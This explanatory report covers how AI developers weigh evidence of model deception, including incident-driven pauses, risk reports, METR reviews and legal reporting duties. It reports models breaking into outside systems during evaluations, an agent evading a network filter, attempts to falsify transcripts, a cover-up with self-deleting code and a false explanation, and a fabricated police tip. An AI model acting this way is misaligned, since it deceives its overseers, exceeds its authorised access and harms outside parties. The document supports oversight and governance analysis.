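|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | One credible alarm | Hours to weeks of staff time |
| Change training data or environments | A repeated pattern that staff can trace to particular tasks or data | Some retraining and the loss of useful data |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Signs that the fault is absent from that checkpoint | All the training since then |
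| Restrict tools or access | A credible alarm about something those tools make possible | Slower work until staff lift the restriction |
| Delay release | Agreement between different methods, or a proven dangerous capability | Revenue and part of a lead over competitors |
| Pause training | Failed safeguards, or a serious fault that is still growing | Idle staff and processors across many projects |
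| Notify authorities | Conduct that meets a legal definition, or a danger that others must act on | Bad publicity and wasted official attention |

The order is approximate. Restricting an agent's tools for a day can come first, since it is easy to reverse and may be less of a burden than a long investigation.

A simple rule relates the evidence to the cost. Suppose a response costs C and would prevent harm H if the warning is right. It is worthwhile when the probability p that the warning is right satisfies

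p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If a deceptive model would do 1,000 units of harm, a response that does 1 unit of harm is worthwhile when the probability that the model is deceptive is above 0.1%. A delay that does 100 units of harm is worthwhile only above 10%, and a pause that does 500 only above 50%.

Now suppose that 1% of models are deceptive in this way, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. After one alarm, the probability that the model is deceptive is

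(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

In this example, one alarm justifies a delay but not a pause. If a second method that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes also raises an alarm, the probability of deceptive planning rises to about 77%, which would justify a pause. Nobody knows these rates for a frontier model, but the example shows why a developer should hesitate to stop training because of one probe and should quickly check the alarm with another method.

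An investigation alone can be a large job. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as serious. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after releasing newer models.

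False alarms also make people less careful. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 describes how the company's coding agent asks users to approve many of its commands. This check seems weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because users almost never find anything malicious, so they stop looking closely.

### What triggered the decisions of 2026

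Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its capabilities, not because of any sign that it was deceptive. thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that anyone with access could have used it to find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the partners time to repair their software first. The interpretability work on concealment led to changes in the model's training, which is much easier than restricting access.

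*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a reply in which Amodei writes that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He estimates that the company gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

The pauses later in the year followed actions that models had taken. On 31 August, a month after disclosing the first three break-ins, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

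OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. The pause came after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened network access and permissions. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August.

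A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

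| Decision | Reported evidence | Reported role of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Helped change training, but did not trigger the restriction |
| Anthropic's pause of training environments | Followed break-ins during evaluations | None |
| OpenAI's August pause | Access to outside systems during testing | None |
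| OpenAI's September pause | Evasion of a network filter, or probing of government sites | None |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Actions beyond the model's authorised scope in tests | None |

Interpretability may have contributed in ways the companies did not publish. But a break-in would persuade managers more easily than an active feature would, because the victim can confirm a break-in from its own records, while a feature labelled "concealment" may be mislabelled.

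Developers made major decisions after capability tests or actual misconduct. Evidence from inside the model had more influence on smaller responses, such as repairing training data, changing environments and repeating evaluations while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

Access restrictions also came after misconduct. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 found a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a made-up tip. The police system classified it as spam. In October Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. A developer could reasonably impose a similar restriction after an internal warning, because it can lift the restriction if the warning turns out to be wrong.

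### How Anthropic's risk reports use internal evidence

Developers also use interpretability in formal arguments that a model is safe enough to use. The *Sabotage Risk Report* considers whether Opus 4.6 might misuse its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

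Anthropic argues that its training is unlikely to produce a model with a consistent dangerous goal, that its assessment found no such goal, that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden one from that assessment, and that the model has a limited ability to plan covertly. Interpretability contributes to the second and third points. Researchers spent several person-weeks looking for anything suspicious in the model's internals, and they ran most of the important evaluations both with and without steering the model away from recognising that it was being tested.

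Anthropic gives this evidence a limited role. It thinks the investigation would probably have found a misaligned goal active in many kinds of situation, but probably not one active only in situations the researchers did not study. The company says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to rule out deception by studying a model in isolation, so it also relies on experience with earlier models, behavioural tests and monitoring.

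The report is much less specific about what a bad internal result would mean. It lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including these:

- A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, where Opus 4.6 completed secret side tasks without detection in at most 18% of attempts.
- A new model does much more of its reasoning outside readable text.
- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model is doing in an important setting.
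- A model's measured ability at risky tasks peaks early in training and then declines without an innocent explanation.

One of these tripwires is a new alignment audit with "major new concerning findings". These could include findings from interpretability, but Anthropic does not define "major", and none of the tripwires is a probe score or a feature activation. Reaching a tripwire means that the old safety argument may no longer apply unless Anthropic gathers more evidence, but it doesn't require a pause.

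The report also describes how the company handles ordinary alarms. A Claude monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produced for most employees, and it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

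If 10 of the 10,000 alarms were real and the researcher had chosen 20 transcripts at random, they would have had only a 2% chance of reading a real one. The filter and the summaries should improve those odds considerably, but Anthropic had tested only the first monitor, not the filter or the process as a whole. In the largest test, that monitor caught 91% of bad transcripts.

Staff are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. Anthropic had not measured how well its follow-up investigations worked, and it warned that they might miss subtle misalignment if there was no "smoking gun". An unexplained feature activation is this kind of inconclusive evidence.

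### The August report and METR's reviews

By August the argument had become more detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, separating known faults from unknown ones and widespread faults from those that depend on context. None of these claims is specifically about the model's internals. Internal evidence bears most directly on a supporting claim, that the alignment assessment makes a severe and widespread unknown fault unlikely. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which white-box methods can help investigate.

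The report covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development overall. The report attributes its higher estimate of misalignment risk to the cybersecurity incidents, so misconduct again had more influence than readings of the models' internals.

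METR's reviews show how much an outside evaluation depends on what the evaluator can see. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report, along with other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places. In another report that year, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

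In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess whether the stated evidence supported the conclusion, but could not rerun a probe or inspect an activation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. According to thezvi, METR questioned the August report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

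### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a more demanding form of risk argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed them for training as well as deployment.

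Training is harder to cover because the argument must hold while the model keeps changing. A safety case might cite a probe that works at the first checkpoint as evidence that the model is not hiding its intentions from the monitors. By the tenth checkpoint, the probe may have stopped working. The case would have to specify how often staff will retest the probe and what happens to the training run if it fails.

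A useful safety case would also state in advance which findings would defeat it. This would give internal evidence a clearer role than it has in the Opus 4.6 report. For example, the developer could say it will stop training if a probe raises far more alarms than expected and a second method supports the result. Without such a statement, the developer can use clean readings to justify continuing but respond to bad ones with only more discussion.

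No developer appears to have published a threshold at which it must restrict, delay or pause a model because of an internal signal alone. The scoring method for Mythos 5.2 comes closest, because a judge can give a transcript a high score only if there is internal evidence, but the method doesn't specify what Anthropic must do next.

### Whether a probe alert triggers a legal duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

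This duty applies only when the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

A probe alert or an active feature without harmful conduct would almost certainly not qualify, because the model has to *use* a deceptive technique. The Mythos Preview session with the self-deleting code comes closer, because the model acted against its developer's restrictions, outside any evaluation, and gave a false explanation. But Anthropic could argue that secretly editing a few files did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Internal evidence might help establish that the model was being deceptive, but it would not settle whether the conduct materially increased that risk.

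The exception for evaluations might not cover the agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had designed the exercises to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The developer is the first to judge whether those attempts showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Internal findings could reach the state less directly through the summaries that large developers must regularly send it of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that put a threshold for internal signals in its framework could therefore break the law by ignoring that threshold. It could still change the framework if it published its reasons.

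A company's legal compliance framework may differ from its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticisms thezvi reproduces, objects that Anthropic created a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the Californian law and the EU's AI Act, applies to internal models in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview happened during internal use, so excluding internal models would leave out some of the most relevant cases.

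New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the earlier example, staff needed ten days to confirm a finding and four more to decide what to do. If the reporting period began with the first alarm, they would just meet California's limit but miss New York's by 11 days. Developers can argue that they have not discovered an incident until they have confirmed it, so ambiguous internal evidence may also delay the start of the reporting period.

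Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for initial reports of serious incidents, depending on the kind of incident. These incidents involve harm such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious cybersecurity breaches, so a warning from a model's internals would not count on its own.

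The code's model reports are more relevant. In them, developers must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. They must update the report if they have reason to think the explanation has been materially undermined. A single feature activation would rarely require an update, but a validated probe that repeatedly detected lies about a hidden goal might, even if the model had not harmed anyone.

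OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements in the United States. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposes that they be "capability-based". Such rules would apply to a model based on what it can do, so evidence of deception might have no effect unless lawmakers specifically included it.

### Why developers may discount ambiguous evidence

In the earlier calculation, a deceptive model did 1,000 units of harm and a delay cost 100. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, while the developer would bear nearly all the cost of a delay. If the developer would bear only 200 units of the harm, the probability of deception needed to justify a delay, from its point of view, rises from 10% to 50%. A delay that cost 500 units would never be worthwhile for the developer, even if the warning were certain to be right.

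A developer that pauses after a warning may fall behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argues that his company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. This may be true, but the same argument can justify continuing after almost any uncertain warning. Calvin makes a related criticism, citing Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

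Calvin also gives an example of how a company can interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins by Claude were best understood as a result of misconfigured tests, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter. The tests were misconfigured, because they connected Claude to the internet after telling it it was in a simulation. But this does not explain everything Claude did once it was connected, and a company under pressure may stop at the more comfortable explanation.

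Developers sometimes accept expensive false alarms. Amodei writes that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors use this to win customers. Anthropic keeps the filters because it has seen worrying test results and blocked possible attempts at misuse. The filters target a specific danger and block individual requests without stopping the whole business. A warning about a possible hidden goal doesn't identify a specific danger, and developers can't act on it by blocking individual requests.

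### The case for thresholds set in advance

Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for developers to reinterpret a warning when a release date is close. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is one example. If a similar rule had applied in June, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop the exercises rather than let them continue.

*Position*, a paper by Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) on AI systems that deceive their developers, proposes that a developer should not deploy a model, even internally, if it can evade the controls meant to guard it and could plausibly cause severe harm. This rule depends on what the model can do, so nobody has to prove that it intends to deceive. Duan and colleagues also warn that competition may discourage companies from keeping their models easy to monitor unless regulators step in.

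A fixed probe score would make a poor threshold, because retraining can change what the score means. A better rule would compare the number of alarms with the number expected from a recent test of the same model version. Suppose a probe has a 1% false-positive rate and monitors 10,000 sessions. If its mistakes are independent, it should raise about 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10. A developer could respond as follows:

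1. At 130 alarms, staff investigate and retest the probe.
2. At 150 alarms, they also restrict the model's tools until they have an innocent explanation.
3. If steering experiments or another method support the warning, they delay the release and call in an outside evaluator.

The developer would need to adjust the numbers, because false alarms often cluster around particular tasks. The rule would also miss a single serious deception among thousands of honest sessions, so it could only supplement a review of individual alarms. The rule would still commit the developer to a response before anyone knew which release the alarms would affect. To keep the count meaningful, the developer would have to avoid training the model to lower the probe's score.

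Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in its August report. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) describes the company's current safety policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can revise it at any time. Flexibility has some value while the science is changing quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to let a company revise a threshold for future models but not for one that has already crossed it.

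Rules also depend on the people who apply them. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a statement from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in 2026. He argues that companies need to look beyond specific rules and laws to their culture. A threshold would have helped OpenAI's staff in June only if they had been willing to enforce it.

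### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A dispute over automated research shows why developers should not be the only judges of their own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, in comments quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

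That threshold concerned the pace of research, which people can at least try to measure from outputs. A threshold based on a model's internals would leave even more room for disagreement about labels, error rates and alternative explanations.

METR had much better access for the November review than for the October one. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the removed material was important to its findings. An evaluator checking an internal warning would need similar terms, along with the model's activations, the examples used to test the probe, and a way to run its own steering experiments.

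Outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluator starts work. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth break-in while assembling material to share with METR.
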